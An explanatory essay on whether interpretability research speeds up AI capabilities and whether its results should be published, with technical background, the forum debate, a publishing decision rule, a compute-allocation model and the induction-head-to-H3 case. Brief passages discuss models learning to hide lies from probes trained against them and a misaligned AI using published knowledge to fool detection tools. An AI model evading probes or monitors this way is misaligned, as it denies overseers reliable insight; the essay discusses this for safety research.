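# Interpretability research, capability gains, and what AI labs publish

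## How understanding a model could help someone build a stronger one

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. It is needed because developers of modern AI design a training process and, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Many researchers took up the subject for safety, hoping to detect deception or dangerous knowledge that a model's answers do not reveal. But an engineer who knows how a model works may also see how to improve it, and Sharkey and colleagues include more efficient architectures and better training procedures among the benefits they expect. Researchers therefore disagree about whether the work makes AI safer on balance and whether they should publish all of it.

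### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "unhappiness" might become "un", "happi" and "ness". The model computes a probability for every token that could come next after a given run of tokens. It does this using weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed from one text to the next. Activations are the temporary numbers that the model computes from a particular text. If a toy model multiplies its input by a weight of 0.5, an input of 3 gives an activation of 1.5 and an input of 4 gives an activation of 2.

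Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both modules add their output to the vector they receive. With h for the vectors that enter a layer, and leaving out some rescaling steps, the layer computes

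h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can separate what each component contributed, or delete one contribution and see how the output changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gives this additive structure as a main reason why transformers suit mechanistic analysis.

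An attention module contains several attention heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. If the rows of the matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, the head computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V,

where d is the length of each query and key. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of query and key, higher where the two match better. Division by √d keeps long vectors from producing extreme scores, and the softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then takes an average of the values with those weights. Suppose that d is 4 and that the query for "it" scores 4, 2 and 0 against the keys for "cat", "mat" and "the". Division by 2 leaves 2, 1 and 0, which softmax converts to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so most of what the head adds at "it" comes from "cat".

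In a model that generates text, each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions. The keys and values of earlier tokens therefore do not change as the text grows, so the model can store them in a KV cache instead of computing them again. To produce token 1,001, the model computes a query, key and value for only the latest token and compares that query with the stored keys. The cache for a text of 100,000 tokens takes about 13 gigabytes of memory in a model with 32 layers that stores 1,024 key numbers and 1,024 value numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes a number. Anyone who can show which entries the model does not need can save money by leaving them out.

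### What researchers look for

Many neurons, the single units in an MLP, respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers can't interpret a model simply by matching each neuron to one concept. They look instead for features, which Barez and colleagues define as structures in a model's activations that predict the presence of a concept and, when altered, change behaviour connected with it. A feature is often a combination of neurons. *The Story So Far* gives a small example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". In large networks the number of such combinations can far exceed the number of neurons. The superposition hypothesis is that models represent more features than they have dimensions, and Barez and colleagues treat it as unproven for large models.

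A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. One well-known circuit uses two attention heads to continue "Ms Okafor arrived and Ms" with "Okafor". The second head, called an induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

Nobody can list the features of a large model by hand, so researchers often train a sparse autoencoder to find candidates. This is a small network that splits an activation vector h into many coefficients z, few of them active at once, and then rebuilds h from them. Training in the standard version minimises

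‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where D is the part that rebuilds the vector. The first term penalises inaccurate copies, the second penalises using many or large coefficients, and λ sets the balance between them. An autoencoder for vectors of 4,096 numbers might have 32,768 features, of which 32 are active on a given token, and a researcher would name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The tool's usual justification is that single neurons are too tangled to read. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, weaken that justification: they found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders.

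Researchers can use steering vectors to change a model as well as to study it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then backs down when the patient insists that it was only stress. A researcher collects pairs of statements, one that maintains an honest assessment and one that abandons it to please the user, and records the activations each produces at a chosen layer. The steering vector v is the average difference between the two groups of activations. While the chatbot writes, the researcher replaces each activation h at that layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and the chatbot becomes less likely to back down. This requires no retraining, but vectors from one set of examples often work less well on related tasks.

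### Why a cheaper model is usually a stronger one

A capability gain is an improvement in what a model can do, such as solving problems that it used to fail. An efficiency gain is the same performance for less computing, memory or data. The distinction matters when one reads a particular result, but an efficiency gain seldom stays a mere saving. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the link with a simple model in which an investment i buys performance p:

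p = fₐ(fₕ(i)).

Here fₕ converts money into computing operations and depends on hardware prices, while fₐ converts operations into performance and depends on algorithms. A better algorithm raises fₐ, so more developers can afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Each developer also gets more performance from the same budget, which they call the performance effect. If a new method halves the computing needed for a given result, a developer with $10 million can train a model that would have cost $20 million. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* expresses the same idea as "effective compute", the computing a developer uses multiplied by the efficiency gain.

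The access effect can be large. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021 because of cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The performance effect means that the largest spenders benefit too, and Pilz and colleagues expect them to keep reaching new capabilities first. One exception is programs that recognise handwritten digits, which have exceeded 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further efficiency makes them cheaper but hardly better. Pilz and colleagues also assume that developers have enough training data, and their analysis concerns the cost of training. Savings in running a model, such as a smaller KV cache, can make it stronger in a different way, because the developer can use them for longer inputs or more reasoning steps per answer.

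*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* brings together three estimates, which imply that the computing needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. Most of the improvement seems to come from very few changes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of computing, to the move from an older recurrent design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and training data. Most other innovations contributed less than a factor of 1.5. At the pace of those three estimates, a factor of 1.5 equals about four months of ordinary progress, which is a reasonable guide to how much an engineering trick derived from interpretability might contribute. A finding that led to a successor to the transformer could contribute much more.

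The largest models have improved more because of spending on compute than because of new ideas. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that training compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period it covers, while algorithmic advances shared by all developers improved efficiency 7.5-fold. But it also reports that developers differed by up to a factor of 61 in the compute they needed to reach the same capability, and that the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. If interpretability yields efficiency gains, they will most likely appear first in small, cheap models.

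### Three routes from a finding to a better model

In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan describe three ways interpretability could produce a capabilities externality, meaning a capability or efficiency gain that others get from work done for safety.

The most obvious way is through a finding that directly improves a model. For example, someone might alter a network to make it easier to understand and find that it also performs better. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no such case. The closest example they could cite was a study of SoLU, a change to the MLP that made some networks easier to interpret with almost no loss in performance. Sharkey and colleagues later pointed to other possibilities, including identifying computations that a model can skip without changing its answer, and finding what a small model has failed to learn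 from the larger one it imitates.

A finding can also motivate somebody else's design. Hobbhahn and Chan found two papers that gave work on induction heads as a core motivation, and their authors confirmed it. An explanation can have this effect even if it is incomplete or not quite right, because a designer may need only a hint about which operations a good language model has to perform.

Finally, interpretability tools can speed up ordinary development. A team may want a model to learn a concept through fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. If looking inside the model after each attempt shows whether the model has learned the concept, the team can try more variants in the same time. This help is hard to trace because nothing in the finished design shows that the tools were used.

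In April 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan judged that interpretability had been "counterfactually responsible for very few capability gains" beyond those two papers. They thought most advances had come from broad insights combined with trial and error.

### Judging causal credit

The difficult part of that judgement is deciding whether the finding mattered "counterfactually". An earlier finding deserves causal credit for a later gain to the extent that the gain depended on it and would not have come soon without it. A citation is weak evidence of this, since researchers sometimes cite a theory to explain a design they reached by experiment. Four questions give a firmer basis for assigning credit.

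1. Do the builders name the finding as a reason? A statement that it led them to their design counts for more than an entry in a bibliography. Silence proves little where a company keeps its methods private.
2. Did it change the design? There should be an identifiable element, such as a new type of layer or a rule for discarding parts of the KV cache, that follows from the finding and that earlier versions lacked.
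3. Does removing that element hurt performance? Engineers call this test an ablation. A drop in performance shows that the element works, though someone might have thought of it without the finding.
4. Did a developer use the result in a released model? Gains in small experiments may shrink, or grow, at larger scale, and a company that ships a method has usually tested it against cheaper alternatives.

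Suppose researchers discover which entries in a KV cache a model rarely uses, and a company then discards those entries. The answer to all four questions is yes if the company credits the discovery, its earlier products kept the whole cache, discarding the same number of entries at random does more damage, and the new method reaches customers. The discovery would still deserve only modest credit for the improvement if several other groups had been about to reach the same rule by trial and error. The questions also fit the first two routes better than the third, because a tool that only saved a team a few weeks would fail the second question even though it helped.

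### How the dispute arose

The worry that safety research can also make models more capable predates its application to interpretability. In June 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika used the term "capabilities externalities" in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* for increases in general ability that are a side effect of pursuing a safety goal. They had in mind work such as training models on human preferences, which can make a model more useful overall as well as better behaved. They asked safety researchers to measure both effects and to show that a method improved safety more than progress in capabilities would have anyway.

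Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, applied the worry to interpretability in spring 2023. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares supported the research and guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. He expected that to change if the field succeeded, and thought researchers would then have to do some of the work in private. Hobbhahn and Chan published their analysis in April, together with the sharply differing opinions of several colleagues, and in July *The risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research* referred to a growing number of researchers with similar concerns. The concern has not become standard. In 2026, Barez and colleagues listed four risks of mechanistic interpretability, but did not include faster progress in capabilities: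 false confidence, failure in deployment, use by attackers and the diversion of resources from other safety work.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that researchers use "mechanistic interpretability" inconsistently, and reserve the term for work on the mechanisms by which networks generalise. Barez and colleagues require a study to engage with a model's internals and establish causes by intervening on them. By that standard, a probe (a simple classifier that reads some property from a model's activations) is not mechanistic until somebody alters the activations and observes the effect. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan printed, doubted that interpretability was the right category to ask about, since basic insights from any part of machine learning carry similar risks. The definition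 affects how many cases count, because an engineer who improves a model after plotting where its attention goes has used interpretability in the broad sense but perhaps not in the strict one.

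## The arguments that publishing interpretability helps or harms

The dispute is mainly about how much publication helps safety, how much it helps capabilities, and who would act on a result first. Most of the arguments appeared on online forums, where researchers state their views informally, and at least one researcher later withdrew part of what he had written.

### Reasons to hold results back

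In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares concludes that researchers will eventually have to do some of the work in private. He argues that developers will use any insight that improves their models, whatever its discoverer intended, and that interpretability good enough to change how AI turns out will start producing such insights before it makes anyone safe. He concedes that closure slows research and hinders the field's growth, and that keeping ordinary capabilities research private matters much more. He also allows that open sharing could bring powerful AI sooner and still improve the odds of a good outcome, though he doubts that it does. He would like a network of people across organisations who share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities.

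A commenter on the essay thought that Soares underestimated the harm of secrecy because he saw interpretability as a theory to be completed. Much of it is software, which improves when thousands of users find faults and make small changes, as happened with the programming libraries for training networks. Secrecy would therefore hold the field back far more if it advances through use than if it advances through a few big insights. The commenter would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their own models.

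Lucius Bushnaq, whose opinion Hobbhahn and Chan printed in 2023, argued that the big insights from interpretability are likely to be dangerous. He thinks that detecting deception reliably requires far more understanding than anyone has. As a rough standard, researchers would need to understand language models well enough to write one by hand in the programming language C, with no training, that performed about as well as GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. Engineers found today's architectures mostly by guesswork, so Bushnaq sees little sign that they are close to the best possible with existing chips and data. Anyone who could write GPT-2 by hand could therefore probably design something much better than current models. If he is right, the scarcity of capability gains from interpretability so far is not reassuring, because it reflects how little the field understands. Bushnaq wanted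 researchers to set up vetting and confidentiality agreements early, since organisations had no secure way to share such findings.

His standard may be too high. A thermometer detects a fever without explaining it, and a detector might catch some kinds of deception even if nobody fully understands the model. Hobbhahn and Chan also observe that most advances came from broad ideas and trial and error, which suggests that developers can make progress without deep understanding. But trial and error becomes more expensive as models grow, and another commenter on Soares's essay suggested that developers might then turn to interpretability for ideas.

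Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, was more concerned with who would use an insight first. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), he argued that capabilities are easier to improve than safety because developers have clear measures of speed and accuracy but none of safety. Convergence Analysis, a research group, adds in *The risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research* that commercially minded researchers vastly outnumber those who work on safety. If so, capabilities researchers will tend to be the first to use a shared insight. Segerie's example was the logit lens, a technique that reads off which token a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. He wrote that its practical use was to make models answer faster, not to detect deception. But the engineers who made models faster with a similar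 method did not cite the logit lens, so the example is weak evidence that it led to their work.

These premises are also not enough to support the conclusion. People who already have many ways to make progress may gain little from one more, while one workable method could matter a great deal in a field that has none. And if safety-minded researchers left interpretability, companies might do the same work with less care. Convergence Analysis acknowledges this drawback but expects it to be small because those researchers are so few. It advises them to choose safer subjects within the field, such as studying what an AI system values rather than how it plans, and making models understandable to people rather than to other AI systems.

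Publication could also do harm without improving any model. Suppose researchers publish a probe that scores how closely a model's activations resemble those it has when lying, and a developer penalises high scores during training. The model might become more honest, or it might represent lies in a way that the probe doesn't detect, and the score would look the same in both cases. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore wanted researchers to keep some tests in reserve. They also pointed out that future models may read published accounts of how people test them.

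Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, answered part of this worry in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). Some safety researchers regard any training on a model's internals as forbidden. Nanda wants them to study it because some goals, such as getting a model to do something for the right reasons, may be easier to specify through internals than through behaviour. He expects that after training against one fixed probe, researchers could probably train a new probe that works. He is more worried about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, which may produce a model that simple probes can't read at all. He also questions whether interpretability is ready to serve as a final test, and knows of no lie detector that he trusts.

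Nanda's critics replied that a developer who trains on a model's behaviour can still check its written reasoning and, failing that, its activations, but a developer who trains on activations has no deeper level left to check. They expected companies to adopt any useful method unless somebody had already shown that it hid bad behaviour. One compromise would be to publish how to build detectors but keep particular detectors secret. This would work only if training against one detector leaves the others working, which Nanda lists as an open question.

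### Reasons to publish

When Hobbhahn and Chan asked for his opinion in 2023, Nanda argued for openness because the field was immature. He thought interpretability was crucial to safety but that researchers were not yet good at it. He thought they would improve faster in a large field that included academics with no special interest in safety, who would need published work to learn from and build on. Nanda accepted that some of these academics would be excited about capabilities, and called "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard. He wanted researchers to ask whether a result would directly help someone improve models without adding to anyone's understanding. But he considered more indirect effects too hard to predict, and thought newcomers worried about them far too much.

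A critic in the same discussion replied that prestige in machine learning comes largely from people who work on capabilities, who most admire work that helps them. The critic preferred invitation-only workshops. But these would exclude people without connections, and Hobbhahn and Chan counted reaching such people among the main benefits of publication. They also thought that researchers are more careful with work that others will check.

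Richard Ngo, another of the safety researchers they asked, thought it straightforwardly good to publish almost all mechanistic interpretability work. He considered the worry about publishing so minor that he assumed most objectors were applying a moral rule rather than estimating consequences. Soares agrees with much of this, since he too sees open capabilities research as the larger problem. But even if the worry is relatively minor, a researcher with no influence over what AI companies publish still has to decide whether to publish each of her own findings.

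Hobbhahn had earlier argued that the benefits to safety would come first, the reverse of Segerie's claim. In *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (2022), he took the idea from biosecurity. Scientists who make a virus more dangerous in order to study it have certainly created a threat, while the vaccine remains uncertain. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses protects people without giving an attacker anything new. Hobbhahn thought interpretability was more like the broad vaccine, for several reasons:

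- A tool that reveals a dangerous model lets its developer switch the model off at once, whereas turning the same information into a better model takes further work.
- Researchers can use the tools on small models, and during training, so they need not build or release anything dangerous to learn from it.
- Methods developed for one kind of network often carry over to others.
- Safety probably requires a detailed understanding of the system, while capabilities researchers can try things and measure whether they work.

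He allowed that a close study of one phenomenon may have almost no defender's advantage. The worst case, in his view, is understanding a system well enough to improve it but not why it improved. He gave the example of scaling laws, the formulas that predict how performance rises with model size, data and computing. He also saw some chance that Nanda's study of grokking, in which a small network suddenly switches from memorising examples to solving the general problem, would eventually help people train models faster. Nanda replied that this kind of work worried him least, because it concerned toy models far from the frontier. Another commenter thought the defender's advantage would disappear once a tool was online, since a misaligned AI trained on the internet would already know how the tool worked and how to fool it.

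Hobbhahn and Segerie seem to have different kinds of finding in mind. A detector for dangerous behaviour has an immediate protective use, as Hobbhahn says, while an explanation of why one architecture learns faster than another has an immediate commercial one, as Segerie fears. By 2023 Hobbhahn himself, writing with Chan, recommended caution by default. He thought that foundational insights carried the most risk and that detection methods such as probes carried less.

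Some defenders of publication also argue that capability gains from interpretability are better than other gains. If people improve a model because they understand it, they should end up with a model they can understand, which is safer than an equally capable one built by scale and guesswork. Hobbhahn and Chan raised this possibility but doubted the advantage would last, because other developers would quickly modify the new design by trial and error. The argument also applies only to some improvements. For example, a rule for discarding entries from the KV cache saves memory but doesn't make the rest of the model easier to understand.

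Stephen Casper observed that most methods that make a network easier to interpret also make it perform worse. This lowers the risk from publishing such methods, and he thought it might make publishing them extra important. He suggested that work too risky to publish may often be better not done at all, since secret results can leak and others can copy them, and that anyone who does take it on should have no financial stake in the result. Nanda largely agreed, and thought that choosing which project to do mattered more than deciding whether to publish. Casper's advice is hard to reconcile with Bushnaq's position, because Bushnaq expects the understanding that safety most needs to be the most dangerous.

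### How much safety there is to gain

The other half of Segerie's 2023 argument was that interpretability does little for safety, in which case even a small push to capabilities outweighs the benefit. He wrote that whatever one wants to do with interpretability, one can probably do better without it. Researchers mainly hoped to use it to detect deception. Segerie cited a scale by Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, that divides progress in interpretability into eight levels. Only levels seven and eight provide some means of dealing with deception, and Segerie put the field at level two. He doubted that a list of a model's features would help, because a model with a feature that responds to guns may merely recognise them. There may also be no deceptive plan to find. Hubinger compared such a model to a factory cleaning robot, which has no plan for a jungle but would still do something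 if placed in one.

Segerie predicted that if a company discovered deception in a language model, it would most likely do so by prompting the model. He also feared that interpretability gave people a false sense of control and drew them away from more useful work. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, an AI safety training programme, were about interpretability.

In the discussion of *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Ngo called the post's reasoning the wrong way to think about new science, arguing that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. Segerie answered that the same defence would justify any research, and that people still have to weigh the benefits against the harms. Hubinger added that other methods of preventing deception looked even harder than interpretability.

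A later reply, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, argues more modestly that one plausible way for interpretability to succeed is enough to refute the claim that it is almost useless. Deception is a high-level behaviour, and perhaps only a few such behaviours are active when a model writes each token. A monitor could then check them with little computation, without anyone having interpreted the rest of the network. The essay does not claim that this is more likely than not. The possibility is enough to justify some research, but gives little guidance on how much to do or whether to publish it.

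Around the start of 2025, Segerie reviewed his essay and withdrew much of its argument about the dangers of interpretability. He thought he had been wrong to say that useful interpretability would be too dangerous to publish, and that sparse autoencoders, if they became useful, probably would not raise capabilities much. He had also become more hopeful about safety uses, though he still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat older methods at a practical task on a realistic model. But he would not be very surprised if interpretability led to a new kind of AI that needed far less data.

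### A rule for a single result

A simple rule makes it easier to see what these people disagree about. Let s be the months of safety progress that publication would bring, p the chance that somebody uses the result to improve capabilities, and c the months by which that use would speed capabilities up. Let r be the months until someone else would have found the same thing. Finally, k is the weight on lost time: with k = 3, getting dangerous capabilities a month earlier is as bad as losing three months of safety progress. A researcher should publish if

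s > k · p · min(c, r).

The rule takes the smaller of c and r because publication can't bring an advance forward by more than the time others would have needed to find it. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | s | k | p | c | r | k · p · min(c, r) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest finding | 0.5 | 3 | 0.05 | 2 | large | 0.3 | publish |
| Large finding | 0.5 | 3 | 0.05 | 12 | large | 1.8 | withhold |
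| Large finding that others will soon make | 0.5 | 3 | 0.05 | 12 | 2 | 0.3 | publish |

In a 2023 essay, Segerie in effect argues that s is close to zero, which would make almost any risk too large to justify publishing. Nanda and Ngo think s is substantial and p is small. Small changes in p matter a lot when c is large. For the large finding in the second row, a researcher should publish only if p is below 1.4%. If capabilities researchers are numerous and quick to use new ideas, p is higher, but r is lower because a larger group will rediscover findings sooner.

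Bushnaq's argument is about s and c rising together. If a deeper finding has ten times the s and c of the modest finding in the first row, then s = 5, c = 20 and the right-hand side is 3, so the researcher should still publish. Greater depth favours secrecy only if c grows faster than s, or if p grows as well. Growth in p is quite likely, since developers will try harder to use an insight worth 20 months than one worth two. If p rises to 0.5, the right-hand side becomes 30.

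Rediscovery can be fast. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. In both cases, though, the original release had already shown that the result was possible, so r may be longer for an unannounced finding. A short r can also reduce s, because safety researchers would soon have had the result anyway, unless it was rediscovered at a company that kept it private.

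Hobbhahn and Chan warned that a few publishing decisions will have most of the impact. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 99 out of 100 findings would each speed up capabilities by 0.1 months and the other would do so by 24 months. With k = 3, p = 0.05 and r large, the loss of safety progress is 1.5 months from the 99 small findings combined and 3.6 months from the large one, or 71% of the total. A good record so far offers little reassurance. If each publication has a 1% chance of being a large finding, and a large finding has a 5% chance of being useful to a developer, there is a 95% chance that a hundred publications will include no large finding that is useful to a developer.

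Withholding everything would be a poor response. If each of the 99 small findings brought 0.1 months of safety progress, withholding them would lose 9.9 months to avoid a loss of 1.5 months. It makes more sense to publish by default and look hard for the rare exception, provided researchers can recognise it in advance. They can also share a result with a limited audience, which reduces both s and p.

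### When safety research also speeds up capabilities

The publishing rule applies to work already done, but a lab also has to decide how much safety research to do. The economist Li Gan models that decision in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). In the model, a lab divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers, starting with shares of 50%, 5% and 45%. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), counts interpretability as safety research, along with alignment and testing.

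The model covers the period from the first AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This period lasts 18 months at the starting shares. For an AI of given ability, the speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of the computing that research receives, so halving R slows it to 71% of its previous speed. Because the lab's total computing keeps growing, this delays the end of the period by 4.1 months.

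Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge S. If F is the level of capability and v the speed at which it rises, the danger of losing control of AI in a given month is

[m(F) + g(F)·v]e⁻ˢ,

with S in the exponent. Here m(F) is the danger of spending a month at that level, and g(F) is the danger of each further step upward. Slower progress means more months of exposure, but it also gives S more time to grow. An increase of 0.69 in S halves all later danger. At full speed the chance of catastrophe is 75%, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present as an estimate.

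A regulator then tries to reduce that chance without taking too much from customers or delaying any level of capability by more than 12 months. Extra computing for safety can come from customers, who lose services now, or from capability research, which delays better models for everyone. In Gan's main case, customers can use all the computing freed when capability research ends. Taking the extra computing from customers then does less harm than taking it from research. Doing so at a constant rate raises the safety share to 14.8% and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 57.7%. Doing more of the safety work early lowers it to 51%.

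So far, safety work has no effect on capabilities, and computing taken from customers leaves every capability date unchanged. Gan then lets each unit of safety computing count as a fifth of a unit of capability research. The speed of research, relative to the starting plan, becomes

√[(R + 0.2A) / (0.50 + 0.2 × 0.05)].

If the lab keeps R at 50% and raises A to 14.5% by giving customers less, this equals 1.018, so capability research runs nearly 2% faster and finishes about six days early.

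The direct harm in the model is small. Under that plan, the chance of catastrophe is 58.7% with the spillover and 58.1% without it. The spillover has a larger effect on how much safety research the regulator can require within the same limit, because better models arrive sooner and make up for some of the services customers gave up. A regulator who knew about the spillover would require more safety research and reduce the chance of catastrophe by a further 5.4 percentage points. Uncertainty about other features of safety research, such as how productive it is, matters much less. Gan tested this only with plans that keep the three shares constant throughout. One such plan, fixed in advance, came within 0.3 percentage points of the best in each of the ten versions of the model without spillover.

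This gives a laboratory a good reason to measure how much its safety work helps its capabilities, but it doesn't settle whether to publish. In the model, the spillover speeds up only the laboratory that did the research. Publication would also help its rivals, and Gan represents rivals only through the 12-month limit on delay. If published findings helped a rival catch up, that limit would have to be shorter, leaving the laboratory less time for safety research. Gan also assumes a value of one-fifth for the spillover, and interpretability's own spillover could be much smaller or larger.

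## From induction heads to hybrid models

The effect of interpretability on capabilities is hard to measure in general, but the influence of one finding is unusually easy to trace. In March 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a long study of induction heads. By the end of that year, a group at Stanford University had used it to design an alternative to attention that needs less computation. In 2025, the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot AI released models that combine attention with later, related designs. It is less clear how much these models depended on the finding, because several of the ideas involved are much older.

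### How an induction head works

A model can use two attention heads in successive layers to continue the text "Ms Okafor arrived and Ms" with "Okafor", even if that name never appeared in its training data. This example assumes that each word is one token.

First, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds the earlier token's identity to the current vector. The vector for "Okafor" then contains the information that "Ms" came before it.

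| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Matches the query "Ms" from position 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ms | nothing | no |
| 2 | Okafor | preceded by "Ms" | yes |
| 3 | arrived | preceded by "Okafor" | no |
| 4 | and | preceded by "arrived" | no |
| 5 | Ms | preceded by "and" | no |

The induction head is in a later layer. Its query at position 5 encodes the current token, "Ms", but each of its keys encodes the token before that key's position, so the query matches the key at position 2. If the scaled score is 6 for position 2 and 0 for the other four, softmax gives position 2 about 99% of the attention. The head then adds the value from position 2, which encodes "Okafor", to the vector at position 5, making "Okafor" more likely as the next token.

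An ordinary one-layer model can't do this, because the keys need information about a neighbouring token, which only an earlier layer could have supplied. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore identifies induction heads by giving a model a string of random tokens followed by the same string again. A head qualifies if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes the model more likely to predict that token.

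### From copying to in-context learning

The Anthropic researchers suspected that this simple circuit caused in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token) between the 50th and 500th tokens. The difference was below 0.15 early in training, then rose quickly to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same period in models of very different sizes, but one-layer models showed neither change.

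The timing could be a coincidence of another kind. A model might learn at that point how to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other useful mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture so that each head could blend the key of a token with the key of the one before:

k′ⱼ = σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁.

The model learns α, and σ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. This "smeared key" gives a single layer the information about the previous token that a previous-token head would otherwise have to supply. One-layer models with this change acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner than they did without the change.

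They also removed heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. They had no such experiments for large models and called the evidence there correlational. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that passed the random-token test and also did something more abstract, such as attending to the matching word in a French sentence while the model processed the German translation.

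Later work has extended the causal evidence somewhat. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that removed every induction head from models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On an artificial prediction task, the two smaller models fell to chance and the largest did far worse than before, while removing an equal number of other heads made little difference. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) worked out how the circuit forms in a simplified two-layer transformer. The training time needed for it to form grows roughly with the square of the text's length.

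### Building a layer to pass the test

Attention is expensive on long texts because it compares each token with every earlier one. Doubling the text quadruples the number of comparisons. A state space model avoids this by keeping a summary of fixed size. For an input u and a state x, it computes

xₜ = Axₜ₋₁ + Buₜ, and then yₜ = Cxₜ + Duₜ,

where A, B, C and D are matrices that it learns in training. The cost of each new token stays the same however long the text is. In 2022 such models were doing well on audio and other continuous data but remained clearly worse than transformers at language.

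In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) looked for the reason with two small tests. They cited Olsson and colleagues' argument that the ability to solve these tests accounts for most in-context learning in transformers. In the induction test, a special marker appears in a sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model must produce the token that followed it the first time. The associative recall test uses several pairs. Given "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the correct answer is 2, which followed the first "a".

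Two existing state space layers, S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS), did badly on one or both tests. Fu and colleagues concluded that the layers lacked two abilities: remembering a token that follows a particular event, and comparing tokens at different places in the sequence. They designed a new layer, H3, to supply both. Leaving out some details, its output is

Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V),

where ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. SSM_shift is a state space model that holds the last few inputs, and SSM_diag is one that can hold information for the rest of the text. Suppose that the layer has read "a" and now reads "2". SSM_shift supplies the key for the previous token, "a", and the multiplication by V stores "2" in association with it. When "a" comes round again, the multiplication by Q retrieves "2".

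This design closely resembles an induction head. SSM_shift plays the same role as the previous-token head, as the smeared key did in Anthropic's experiment. Fu and colleagues describe the first layer as approximating a shift in their sketch of how attention solves the recall test.

The table gives the accuracy of two-layer models on the two tests, and the perplexity of 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

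| Layer | Induction test | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – | – |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| GSS | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 | – |

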